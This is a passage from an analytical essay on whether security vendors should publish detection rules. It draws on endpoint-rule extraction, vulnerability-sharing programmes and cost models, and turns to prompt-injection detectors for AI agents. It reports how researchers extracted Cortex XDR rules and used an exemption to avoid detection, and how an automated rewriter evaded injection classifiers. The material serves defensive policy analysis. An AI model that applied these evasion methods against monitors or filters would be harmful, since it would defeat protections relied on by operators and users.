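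Language models have since made this work faster. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes tests of five commercial endpoint products at TrustedSec, a company that clients hire to attack their systems. Analysis that used to take skilled people weeks took days, although people still had to check the results. Elze adds that vendors can't keep their products from attackers by refusing to sell to researchers, because copies turn up in customer trials, on university download sites and in badly secured online storage.

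Chester, who does similar work at SpecterOps, connected an OpenAI cybersecurity model to a reverse-engineering tool and ran it repeatedly on a copy of Cortex XDR. The model found an inventory of 6,358 malware signatures and 9,350 behaviour rules, decrypted the protected rule files and extracted seven machine-learning models. Chester confirmed that the rules were genuine by triggering alerts he expected from them. He then used an exemption in one rule to copy protected credential data without triggering a local detection. Again, he had the full rule text, and this is a single demonstration.

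The rules came from version 9.1 of the product, in which Palo Alto had removed the broad exceptions and changed its encryption keys. Chester published his account on 29 June 2026, so the new keys protected the rules for about four months at most.

Extraction also allows private testing. The model built software that runs Cortex's malware classifiers on a separate machine, so Chester could score a file without having the product installed. He is also experimenting with language models that imitate a Windows computer and its security product, using the extracted rules to predict which actions would raise an alert. He says this needs more work. If it becomes reliable, an attacker could rehearse most of a break-in without sending the vendor any data.

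TrustedSec and SpecterOps both sell simulated attacks, so they benefit when companies worry about their defences. SpecterOps says it has extracted the rules of every major endpoint vendor, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check. The Cortex results are more credible because InfoGuard had independently decrypted rules from earlier versions and posted them online.

Chester also says that on-host detection provides only a fraction of an endpoint product's benefit. The product also sends activity records to the vendor's servers for analysis, and an attacker can't extract the rules on those servers by taking apart the installed software. Similarly, in agent security, a capable attacker may need only days to read the hidden rules in a skill scanner that a vendor ships, but has to query an injection filter on the vendor's servers to learn how it works.

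### Obscurity and replaceable keys

Critics often dismiss secret rules as "security through obscurity", meaning protection that lasts only while attackers don't know how it works. *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* concluded that such protection doesn't work, after its method revealed enough about a closed product's signatures to evade them.

The objection draws on Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern encryption meets this standard. Anyone can read the method, but a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try, and if a key is stolen, its owner can replace it in moments without changing the method.

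A text-pattern rule has no secret key, so once attackers can read the pattern, nothing secret is left to protect the defender. They know exactly which inputs it flags, and they need only one that achieves their aim without being flagged. If the pattern leaks, the defender can't replace it with a random one, as they could a key, because the new pattern must still catch attacks and leave harmless text alone.

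Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A text pattern has no key, and secrecy may be the only thing that makes a narrow pattern hard to evade, so publishing it removes that protection. The principle gives defenders good reason to avoid relying heavily on text patterns, but little reason to publish them.

Part of the principle still applies, because defenders should expect attackers to obtain the system. Palo Alto stored the material for its decryption keys on each customer's machine, and InfoGuard found that the keys seemed to be the same across customers and versions. Anyone who recovered them once could read everyone's rules. A vendor that expected this would keep broad exceptions out of its rules and put its most sensitive checks on its own servers.

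Some defences rely on a secret that a company can replace whenever it likes, much like a key. Elze recommends canaries, which are fake files, accounts or credentials that no honest user has a reason to touch. Everyone can know that a company uses them as long as attackers don't know which ones are fake. If the company placed a canary credential where an agent could read it, any attempt to use it would reveal the theft, whatever wording had fooled the agent.

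### Secrecy that hides weak products

Secrecy also protects vendors from embarrassment. On his company's blog, Errata Security (2012), Graham accused TippingPoint of misleading its customers. The company's defenders said it based most of its signatures on the underlying flaw rather than a simple pattern, which should catch many different attacks on that flaw. Graham replied that he had read the signatures and that the claim was false. He had built a competing product, so he was not neutral, but the QuickTime signature gives his accusation some support. A small change to the attack would have evaded it, and Graham and Maynor thought it could easily fire on many other QuickTime objects that contained Java code. A customer who couldn't read the signature had no easy way to discover either problem.

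The Cortex exception is stronger evidence, because Palo Alto removed it after InfoGuard's report. Customers had been paying for thousands of behaviour rules without knowing that this one exception could switch off about half of them. Customers who knew could have asked for a fix or used other tools to watch for misuse of the exception. Secrecy hid the exception from most attackers, but it also prevented customer complaints that might have led Palo Alto to fix it sooner.

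As with Sigma's exclusions, someone had to read the rules to find the problem, but Palo Alto could have shown them to an outside auditor without publishing them. The auditor could have signed a non-disclosure agreement like the one 3Com required of customers who wanted its early filters.

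## The case for delayed or restricted release

Showing the rules to an outside auditor is one compromise between publishing them and keeping them secret, but other compromises give more people access. A vendor can publish its rules after a delay, share them only with members it has vetted, or publish most of a rule and withhold the detail an attacker most needs. These options can all give some defenders a head start, but they exclude others.

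### Delay

Under the *Snort Subscriber Rules License Agreement (v. 3.1)*, Cisco gives most new rules for its Snort program to paying subscribers immediately and to registered users, who pay nothing, 30 days later. Subscribers may not share a new rule during those 30 days. Cisco sends changes to existing rules to both groups at the same time. People who don't register can use only a separate set of community rules.

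The delay does little to stop a determined attacker, who can subscribe like anyone else. According to a blog post by Snort (2015), a business subscription in 2015 cost $399 a year for each sensor, or machine running the rules. A ransomware gang can afford that more easily than a school can. The delay does keep new rules from attackers who won't pay, but also from all defenders who won't or can't pay.

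How much those defenders lose depends on how quickly attackers move on. Suppose the daily number of attacks that a new rule would catch halves every 15 days after its release. The share of attacks that arrive during the delay is then

1 − 2^(−30/15) = 75%.

If the number halves every 60 days instead, the share is about 29%. These rates are invented, but free users lose most when a campaign is short.

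The delay makes more sense as a way to pay for the rules. According to Snort's post, the release date had until then been essentially the only difference between the paid and free sets. Proofpoint also sells a feed of network rules, ET Pro, which customers get upon release, and offers its ET Open rules for free, according to the setup guide *Managing Rules*.

ATR seeks $8,000 a month for a second maintainer, which about 240 one-sensor subscriptions at Snort's 2015 price would cover. However, ATR's MIT licence would let any subscriber republish a new rule the same day, and the project promises in its README to keep that licence permanently. It instead offers large sponsors faster turnaround on updates for catalogued software vulnerabilities. As long as those updates go into the public pack, other users benefit from the sponsor's money without waiting.

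Cisco restricts access to its most sensitive rules instead of delaying their release. In 2015 it created a "limited" set, almost entirely for zero-day flaws, which the software's maker has not yet patched. Only subscribers and customers of Cisco's own security products receive these rules, in a protected format that even they can't read. Cisco said it had no plans to give the rules to registered users.

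Thirty days would have been too short for the TippingPoint filters, which shipped months before the patches. But keeping such a rule from free users forever is hard to justify on security grounds. Once the patch is out, the rule reveals much less to attackers, and people who haven't installed the patch still need it. A delay that ended some time after the patch would serve them better than either of Cisco's arrangements.

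### Early details for vetted vendors

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security vendors details of flaws in Microsoft's software shortly before the company publishes its monthly patches. Vendors use this information to write their own detections, so their customers are protected without seeing the details.

Microsoft currently divides the members into four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the monthly patches | Members |
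|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Vendors that must report flaws to a government or other third party |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new vendors |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced vendors that share threat data and deploy protections effectively |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited vendors that help test Microsoft's guidance |

Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not sell attack tools. They must write their own signatures, and they report back 10 and 30 days after each release, including on which flaws they covered. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet these requirements.

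Even so, at least one member has leaked information. In May 2012, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. SC Media's *Chinese firewall maker booted from Microsoft sharing program* reports that the leak led to proof-of-concept code (a working demonstration of an attack) for a major Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched that March.

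SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which pointed to someone inside the programme. Tracing it to one company was harder. HD Moore, then chief security officer at the security company Rapid7, said it was "somewhat surprising that they found it at all", according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. If he was right that leaks were hard to trace, a member tempted to leak had little reason to fear being caught.

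In the better-known case of 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Nobody has confirmed a leak, and the suspicion of one rests mostly on dates. *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* (Satter) reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July. Microsoft disclosed the flaws publicly on 8 July, but the patches were incomplete, and the final fixes came on 21 July, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025).

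Since the attempts began before the public disclosure, the attackers can't have learned of the flaws from the patches. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere". But the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them from someone outside MAPP. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on 25 July, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating. In August a company spokesman said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Beijing denied involvement in the attacks. In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese MAPP members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange mail servers.

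Microsoft still tightened its terms in July 2025, when it stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China has required this since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. Such a law may force a member to pass on a secret even if all its staff are honest, and no non-disclosure agreement can prevent that. Microsoft said these members would get a general written description when the patches came out, and its current terms allow them general information six hours before the patches. If the law covers details that Microsoft supplies, with six hours' notice the 48-hour deadline falls after the patch is public.

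Short notice also hurts honest members. The first SharePoint notice went out two weeks before the patches, while the longest notice in Microsoft's current table is five days. A vendor with five days to write and test a detection may ship a worse one than it would with two weeks.

Microsoft could also admit fewer vendors as members. If each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a hypothetical 1% chance per member, ten members give about a 10% chance of a leak and a hundred give about 63%. Members differ in risk, so removing the riskiest few may help more than the formula suggests. But customers of the removed vendors would get protection later.

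A leak from a closed group can be worse than publication, because attackers get the details while defenders outside the group get neither the details nor a warning. If Microsoft had published the details, those defenders could at least have switched off the affected software.

### Who gets left out

MAPP accepts only commercial security vendors, and their products must block attacks, not just detect them. Microsoft has a separate programme for incident responders, but it doesn't give them the early details. *MAPP Criteria* leaves membership decisions to Microsoft's "sole discretion".

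Small businesses don't need to be members if they buy a member's product, but a small company that runs an open-source agent with a free rule pack may have no vendor that could join. An open project would also struggle to take part in a programme like MAPP. If ATR received details of an unpatched flaw in an MCP server, it could write a rule but couldn't publish it before the patch without revealing the flaw. Its users would have to wait while the members' customers were already protected.

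AI companies have begun to share information about attacks with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and other attempts to get around a model's safeguards among the things members may share, which could include prompt injection. However, its *Progress Update* emphasises risks to public safety, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum describes exchanging information about threats but does not mention detection rules.

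Meserole (2026), who works for the Forum, testified to Congress that it had six member firms in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that build agents on those firms' models may benefit when a member improves its model, but they can't use what the members share to write their own detection rules.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for something broader, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC). Such centres already pass threat reports among companies in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), the AI centre was still in development in February 2026, and an official said the government didn't want to duplicate what private companies were already doing. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the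 information technology sector's centre, IT-ISAC, had argued for using the existing centres. A private organisation in Florida launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, but it is separate from the government's plan.

Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026, handles ordinary software flaws that AI models find. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that AI developers and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and that the government helps them check the flaws and distribute patches. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to say which companies had joined. Gold Eagle could speed up repairs to agent software, but distributing detection rules is not part of its job.

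MoltThreats, from a group called PromptIntel, is the closest thing to a shared feed of detections for attacks on AI agents. Agents report attacks, malicious skills and suspicious tool servers to it. According to PromptIntel's *MoltThreats*, they then download a curated list of validated threats with recommended protections, which they can apply automatically. Each agent also keeps a local policy file of active threats and decision rules. Users install MoltThreats as a skill from a public registry and need an access key.

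An access key is a much weaker barrier than MAPP's contract and vetting, though it makes the feed easier for a small operator to join. An attacker who gets a key can read the same list. The automatic protections might also make many agents block a harmless tool at once if a false report passed validation. A person who reads an open rule pack before installing an update might catch such a mistake.

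### Holding back part of a rule

A company can also publish what a rule detects and keep its settings private. This works best for rules that detect behaviour. Suppose a rule raises an alert when an agent opens more than a certain number of credential files in an hour, and each company chooses the number. Attackers who read the rule learn that opening too many files will raise an alert, but they don't learn how many they can open before it does.

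An attacker could find the hidden limit by testing. If it lies between 1 and 1,000, halving the range with each test finds it in about ten tests. Tests on a copy of the system don't alert the company, but on its live system any test above the limit does. The attacker is safest taking very few files, so hiding the limit can protect most of the credentials even if the rule never fires. It doesn't help a company where a single stolen credential gives access to everything.

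Each company also has to choose its own secret threshold. If most users keep the default published with the rule, attackers can stay below it. Researchers can measure and publish the false-positive rate at the default threshold, but they can't do this for a secret one, so a company that changes the default has to run its own tests.

Canary credentials depend on a local secret of the same kind. ATR's format also lets a company run private rules alongside a public pack, so an attacker who has tested an attack against the whole public pack still can't be sure it will go undetected. Snort's licence likewise lets users keep their changes to rules private, though it encourages sharing them.

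Companies can accidentally reveal that they use private rules. An operator who returns an ATR engine's match report to an attacker reveals more than a plain refusal would, because the prefix in the rule's identifier shows that a private rule caught the attempt, and perhaps who wrote that rule.

Private rules most help companies with staff who can write and test them. A small operator without such staff will probably run the public pack unchanged, so an attacker can test attacks against all of its rules in advance. How the project handles newly discovered gaps matters more to that operator than any private setting.

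ATR's split between public reports of evasions and private reports of vulnerabilities isn't always easy to apply. A paraphrase that one pattern misses belongs in a public report, since the project already says that its patterns miss paraphrases. An exclusion that switched off half the pack, like the exception in Cortex, would be both an evasion and a vulnerability. ATR should ask for a private report in that case, because attackers would learn of the exclusion from a public one before any user had the corrected rules.

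## A break-even calculation for publication

Publishing a rule can bring it to more defenders but also make it easier to evade, so it helps to estimate both effects. More than twenty years ago, Peter Swire, a law professor, and Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked a similar question about computer security in general, and their answers show which quantities matter.

### Swire's four cases

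Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two contradictory slogans, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships." To resolve this, Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders. Combining the two gives four cases, and the table adds an example from agent security to each.

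| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a pattern for a stock injection phrase that every product already blocks | Open source: a behaviour rule that few companies have and attackers can't easily avoid |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: one company's private rule, with exclusions that suit only its own systems | Information sharing: a rule for an unpatched flaw in a widely used MCP server |

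Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to install a defence. Small companies running open-source agents fit this description quite well.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, explains why secrecy often works worse for computers than for armies. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first trespasser, but whether it stops the next one depends on how often trespassers come, what they learn from each attempt and whether they tell each other. Attacks on software are easy to repeat and easy to describe online, so hidden traps soon stop working. Openness can also improve the defence over time, as attacks and outside criticism push its owner to fix it.

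Swire made an exception for surveillance, because a trespasser who falls into a pit has found it, while one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing. He therefore thought openness might suit firewalls but not intrusion detection. Detection rules for agents are a kind of intrusion detection, but only those that silently alert the company's staff resemble the camera. A rule that blocks a tool call is more like the pit, because the attacker can see that the call failed. Companies therefore have more reason to keep the silent rules private.

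In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Dave Aitel (2004) of the security company Immunity objected that Swire was counting the wrong attacks. He pointed out that attackers usually look for flaws in a copy of the program they control, where they can start again as often as they like. He named web applications as one of the few exceptions. His objection applies to a skill scanner that anyone can install, but much less to an injection filter on a vendor's servers.

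Swire's model ranks its quantities only as high or low. One of them, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought L was harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions because they expect attackers to need weeks. Swire agreed in a comment that L was often hard to estimate. Shostack also argued that disclosing a weakness stops helping attackers once they know enough to work out the rest.

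### Anderson's equivalence argument

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that making attacks easier or harder to find helps or hinders attackers and defenders equally. His later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, explains the result and its limits.

The argument is about bugs in software. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so each further hour of testing finds fewer. For a large program, Anderson shows that the chance of a security failure on the next test is roughly

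K / t,

where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Now suppose the vendor hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders had already tested with full access, attackers would succeed only 1/λ as often. But if the defenders' testing was also λ times harder, they did only *t*/λ worth of effective testing and left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel:

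(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t.

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If λ is 5, a bug that took attackers or defenders ten minutes to find takes them 50 minutes.

A closed vendor's own staff can read the code. Anderson argues that outsiders still soon do most of the testing that matters, even if λ is 100, because a large product may have dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones. This argument doesn't work well for detection rules, because users rarely notice missed attacks. The staff therefore keep their advantage over attackers who can't read the rules. Publishing can make up for that only if outside readers find and report many misses that the staff would not.

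The proof also assumes that a system has many bugs, that the bugs are independent of each other, that people find them at random and that someone fixes each one immediately. Detection rules clearly break the last three assumptions:

- **Independence.** If one paraphrase gets past a text pattern, similar paraphrases probably will too. Ordinary software can also break this assumption. Ozment, in a dissertation on the OpenBSD operating system, found that some discoveries of vulnerabilities depended on others. Anderson describes an extreme case, the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. They had been around for some 20 years with little outside attention, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
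- **Random discovery.** An attacker who can read an exclusion can go straight to it. Anderson notes that access to source code also makes it easier to pick out newly added code, where most bugs are. The public history of a rule pack lets attackers pick out new rules in the same way.
- **Immediate repair.** Maintainers take time to correct a rule, and users take more time to install the correction.

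The many gaps in a text pattern mostly help attackers. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who needs only one bug will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has fixed the attacker's bug is roughly 0.1%. If a million paraphrases would defeat a pattern, its maintainers can't make it secure by fixing the gaps they find, whether or not the pattern is public.

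Anderson didn't claim that real open and closed systems are equally secure. When he wrote, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so under the simple model it should have been that much more reliable. He guessed that differences in the quality of code and testing explained why it wasn't. Detection rules also depart far enough from the ideal model that nobody should expect the benefits to attackers and defenders to cancel out.

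### The share of attacks blocked

A simple formula can show how large the departures would have to be. Suppose attacks fall evenly on all deployments of agents, and that a company stops every attack its rule flags. Then

share of attacks blocked = a × r × (1 − e),

where *a* is the share of deployments that use the rule, *r* is its recall before anyone tries to evade it, and *e* is the share of otherwise-caught attacks that evade it. Publishing the rule blocks more attacks if this product is larger for the open version than for the closed one.

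The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Use (*a*) | Recall (*r*) | Evasion (*e*) | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rule | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.4% |
| Open rule | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12% |

In this example, publishing the rule doubles the evasion rate, but two and a half times as many deployments use the rule, so it blocks slightly more attacks overall. Out of 100 attacks, 88 get through when the rule is published and 91.6 when it isn't.

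The open rule stops being better when its evasion rate exceeds

1 − (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72.

If publication doesn't change recall, the open rule's break-even evasion rate depends only on the closed rule's evasion rate and on how much publication increases use. If use only doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4, the break-even rate would be 0.65. If use rose to just 0.25, it would be 0.44, and if use didn't rise at all, any extra evasion would make publication a mistake. Outside corrections could help by improving recall, but a moderate improvement matters less than an increase in use. Raising the open rule's recall from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the break-even rate from 0.72 to 0.76.

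Evidence on use therefore matters as much as evidence on evasion. Only a deployment that runs a rule counts towards *a*, so ATR's list of adopters is little help in estimating *a*.

The formula also reflects Swire's exception for surveillance. Suppose the closed rule alerts staff silently, staff stop every attack it flags, and attackers learn so little that none evade it. The closed rule would then stop 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of attacks, the same share as the open rule in the example, even though far fewer companies use it.

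### Evasion may rise with use

The formula treats use and evasion as independent, but how widely a rule is used may affect how often attackers evade it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams model an attacker who goes after many targets at once and prefers to keep existing tools while enough users remain vulnerable to them. Their model is about software vulnerabilities, but the same reasoning applies to detection rules. An attacker loses little by ignoring a rule that few companies use, but finding a way around it becomes worth the effort once most companies use it.

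Suppose, as another invented example, that the evasion rate is always 0.1 plus the share of deployments that use the rule. This fits both rows of the table. With recall at 0.6, the share of attacks blocked is

0.6 × a × (0.9 − a).

It peaks at about 12.2%, when 45% of deployments use the rule. At 70% use it falls back to 8.4%, the same as for the closed rule at 20% use, because past the peak the extra evasion outweighs the gain from extra users.

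In this version of the example, evasion rises because the rule is popular, not because attackers can read it. Evasion of a closed product would also rise if it won half the market. Someone who compares a popular open rule pack with a little-used closed product could therefore blame publication for evasion that popularity caused. A fair comparison would use rules with similar numbers of users, or test the same rule against attackers with and without access to its text.

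The speed of adoption also matters. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits of a flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. On that pattern, half of the first year's attacks come in the first three months. If attacks covered by a new open rule followed the same pattern, slow adoption could cancel the rule's advantage. Suppose only 20% of deployments used the rule for the first three months and 50% used it afterwards, with an evasion rate of 0.6 throughout. It would block 4.8% of attacks in the first three months and 12% in the rest of the year, or 8.4% over the whole year. That is no better than the closed rule, even though half of deployments would be using the open rule by the end of the year.

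### Attacks that the rule prompts

A published rule may also cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened, by pointing to a flaw or a technique. In the worked example, 91.6 of every 100 attacks get past the closed rule, and 88% get past the open one. The two are equal when the number of attacks with the open rule is

91.6 / 0.88 ≈ 104.1.

So about four extra attacks per 100 cancel the benefit of publication. This assumes the rule blocks the extra attacks as often as the others. If attackers planned around the rule and all the extra attacks got through, 3.6 per 100 would be enough.

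Research on software flaws offers some evidence about whether disclosure leads to extra attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had only limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the targets. But according to an LSE blog post about the study, the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. The post suggests that full disclosure also led defenders to put countermeasures in place sooner, so attackers moved on to other flaws.

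If publishing detection rules had the same effect, it might cause almost no extra attacks over a long period. That would favour publication, though more companies may be unprepared for attacks that come earlier. However, a description of a flaw gives an attacker different information from a rule that detects its use, and the flaws people chose to disclose in full may have differed from the others in ways that affected the attacks.

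Extra attacks are also hard to count because publishing information can make existing attacks easier to see. Cyentia's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs, Are They MVPs Instead* discusses a 47-day shift in when exploitation appears if researchers release working exploit code early. The release may have prompted earlier attacks, but defenders also use exploit code to write signatures, so they may simply have detected attacks earlier. The problem is worse with a detection rule, since its purpose is to make attacks visible, so a rise in alerts after publication doesn't show that attacks rose. Researchers could get a better measure by counting confirmed thefts, which doesn't depend on the rule, or by running the same rule on records from before publication.

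### How patching changes the stakes

Patching stops an attack by removing the flaw it depends on, whether or not a rule would have caught it. Suppose a patch protects a share *p* of targets, and that it is equally common among companies that use the rule and those that don't. The share of attacks that succeed is then

(1 − p) × (1 − a × r × (1 − e)).

If *p* is the same whether the rule is open or closed, the first factor doesn't affect which is better. The break-even evasion rate is still 0.72, and about four extra attacks per 100 still cancel the benefit of publishing. But with 90% of targets patched, successful attacks per 100 fall from 91.6 to 9.16 with the closed rule and from 88 to 8.8 with the open one, so the benefit shrinks from 3.6 attacks to 0.36.

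Patching shrinks the possible damage in the same way, which is the best reason to wait for a patch before publishing a risky rule. Suppose 90% of attacks would evade a narrow pattern once attackers had read it. The published rule would then block only 3% of attacks, and 5.4 more attacks per 100 would get through than if the rule were secret. After 90% of targets had installed the patch, that difference would fall to 0.54 per 100. If the rule revealed an unpatched flaw, waiting might also reduce the number of extra attacks, because fewer targets would be worth attacking. That would shift the break-even point in favour of publication.

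The calculation depends on how many targets have installed the patch, which may be far fewer than could have. Anderson observed that most network attacks of his time used flaws that already had patches. He also mentioned Rescorla's argument that if flaws are unrelated, disclosing and fixing them may do more harm than good. Fixing one flaw out of very many hardly protects the people who install the patch, while disclosing it makes attacks easy against everyone who doesn't.

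Delaying publication of a good rule also lets through attacks that publication would have stopped. In the worked example, these are 3.6 of every 100 attacks that arrive during the delay. Some attacks on agents have no patch to wait for. A developer can fix a faulty MCP server, but not the general difficulty that language models have in telling instructions from data. For a rule against ordinary prompt injection, waiting for a patch could mean never publishing it.

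### What the formula leaves out

Public defences may deter attackers. Swire points out that an army can see a high wall from far away and decide not to attack. If publication deterred enough attackers, it could help defenders even if many attacks evaded the published rule. At an evasion rate of 0.8, the open rule in the example would block only 6% of attacks, less than the closed one, but fewer attacks would get through if the number of attacks fell by more than about 2.6%. That fall would have to be in the total across all companies, so attackers who only switch from one company to another wouldn't count.

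The formula also leaves out false alarms. For an agent that handles 10,000 harmless items a day, ATR's strictest lane would raise about 24 false alarms at its reported rate, and the default lane about 900. Companies that get tired of false alarms will switch rules off, so a pack with high recall and many false alarms may protect fewer deployments than its download count suggests.

The formula also counts every attack as equally harmful. Suppose 20 of every 100 attacks come from skilled attackers and 80 from people using crude tools. The closed rule blocks 8.4% of both kinds. Once the rule is public, all the skilled attacks evade it, and so do half of the crude attacks it would otherwise have caught. The overall evasion rate is 0.6, as before, and the open rule still blocks 12 attacks per 100, but all 12 are crude. If a skilled attack does more than about 3.1 times as much damage as a crude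 one, publishing the rule increases total harm even though the rule blocks more attacks.

Finally, the calculation omits correlated failure, in which many defences fail at the same time for the same reason. Suppose 100 companies each run a rule that a new attack has a 60% chance of evading. If their rules are independent, about 60 companies will be breached, and 90 breaches would be very unlikely. If they all run the same rule unchanged, there is a 60% chance that the attack gets past all 100 and a 40% chance that it gets past none. The average number of breaches is the same, but the bad outcome is much worse, especially if the companies depend on each other or need help from the same few incident responders.

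Sharing a pack can also weaken a single company's protection. A company that buys two independent detectors, each with an evasion rate of 0.6, should expect 36% of attacks to evade both. If both detectors rely on the same open rule to catch those attacks, 60% will evade both, and the second detector adds no protection. Buyers should therefore ask vendors which open packs their products include.

Closed products can also fail together, because a vendor with a large market share may send identical rules to all its customers, and vendors often draw on the same public sources. But a free pack is easier to build into many products, so publication probably increases the risk of shared failure. Swire suggested shipping standard software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might fail against another, though he warned that the variations could introduce new bugs. Companies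 that add private rules to an open pack, or remove exclusions they don't need, get some of the same benefit.

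## What reading the rules adds to what attackers learn by testing

The break-even calculation assumed that 30% of the attacks a rule would otherwise catch evade it if it is closed, and 60% if it is open. Both numbers were invented, and the real gap depends on how much attackers can learn without reading the rule. If testing alone let them evade the closed rule 55% of the time, that rule would block 5.4% of attacks instead of 8.4%, and the open rule would block more until its evasion rate passed 82%, rather than 72%. If testing is slow, expensive or easy to notice, fewer attacks evade the closed rule, and publishing it helps attackers much more.

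### Three levels of access

An attacker may see only a detector's verdicts, have a copy to run, or have the full text of its rules.

| Access | Example | What it saves the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Azure Prompt Shield | Some guessing, since each reply shows whether one input gets through |
| Local copy | Meta's Prompt Guard | The expense and risk of failing where the vendor can see |
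| Full rule text | ATR's open pack | Much of the remaining guessing, especially about exceptions that tests would rarely find |

Some detectors return more than a yes or no. If a service returns a score, the attacker can tell whether a change to the attack helped, even when the service blocks both versions. If it also reports which rule fired, the attacker knows which part to change.

A simple formula shows why a local copy and the rule text save attackers different things. If each attempt costs *c* and has a chance *q* of getting past the detector and still working, the attacker should expect to spend

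c / q

on the first success. A local copy lowers *c*, and reading the rules raises *q*. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attempt costs $2 on a hosted service, counting lost accounts, and a tenth of a cent on the attacker's own machine. Suppose also that one attempt in 50 succeeds without the rule text and one in five succeeds with it.

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | $100 | $10 |
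| Local copy | $0.05 | $0.005 |

Reading the rules cuts the cost of a successful attack to a tenth in both rows. That saves $90 for an attacker who must test on the hosted service, but less than five cents for one who already has a copy.

Reading the rules helps attackers more when the rules contain exclusions, as the Cortex exception showed. If only one random attempt in a million met an exclusion's condition, an attacker with a local copy would spend about $1,000 to find the gap, while one who had read the exclusion could use it immediately.

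Attackers may have a copy of a detector but no readable rules, as with Prompt Guard or an endpoint product whose rules nobody has extracted. When a plain-language criterion is published, they may be able to read it without having the hosted model that applies it. An open pack of text patterns gives attackers both a copy to run and rules to read, so when one of them evades it, it is hard to tell which helped.

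### How far trial and error goes

Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that attackers who can't read a detector's rules can still make substantial progress toward evading it by rewording attacks and trying again. The study covers three small models that classify text as an attack or as harmless: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2. Anyone can download them, but none contains readable rules. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard benchmark, then kept that threshold for the later tests.

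The detectors had large gaps before anyone tried to evade them. They missed only 1% to 14% of standalone jailbreak prompts, but when Biswas planted instructions in documents to change what a model would do, two of the detectors missed 69% of them and the third missed 97%. An attacker may not need to probe these detectors or read any rules to get past them.

Biswas then tested an automated rewriter on 91 planted instructions. A language model wrote four new versions of each, and the rewriter kept the one that got the lowest attack score from the detector.

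| | Prompt-Guard-2 | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before rewriting | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Missed after rewriting | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Missed after rewriting and still worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

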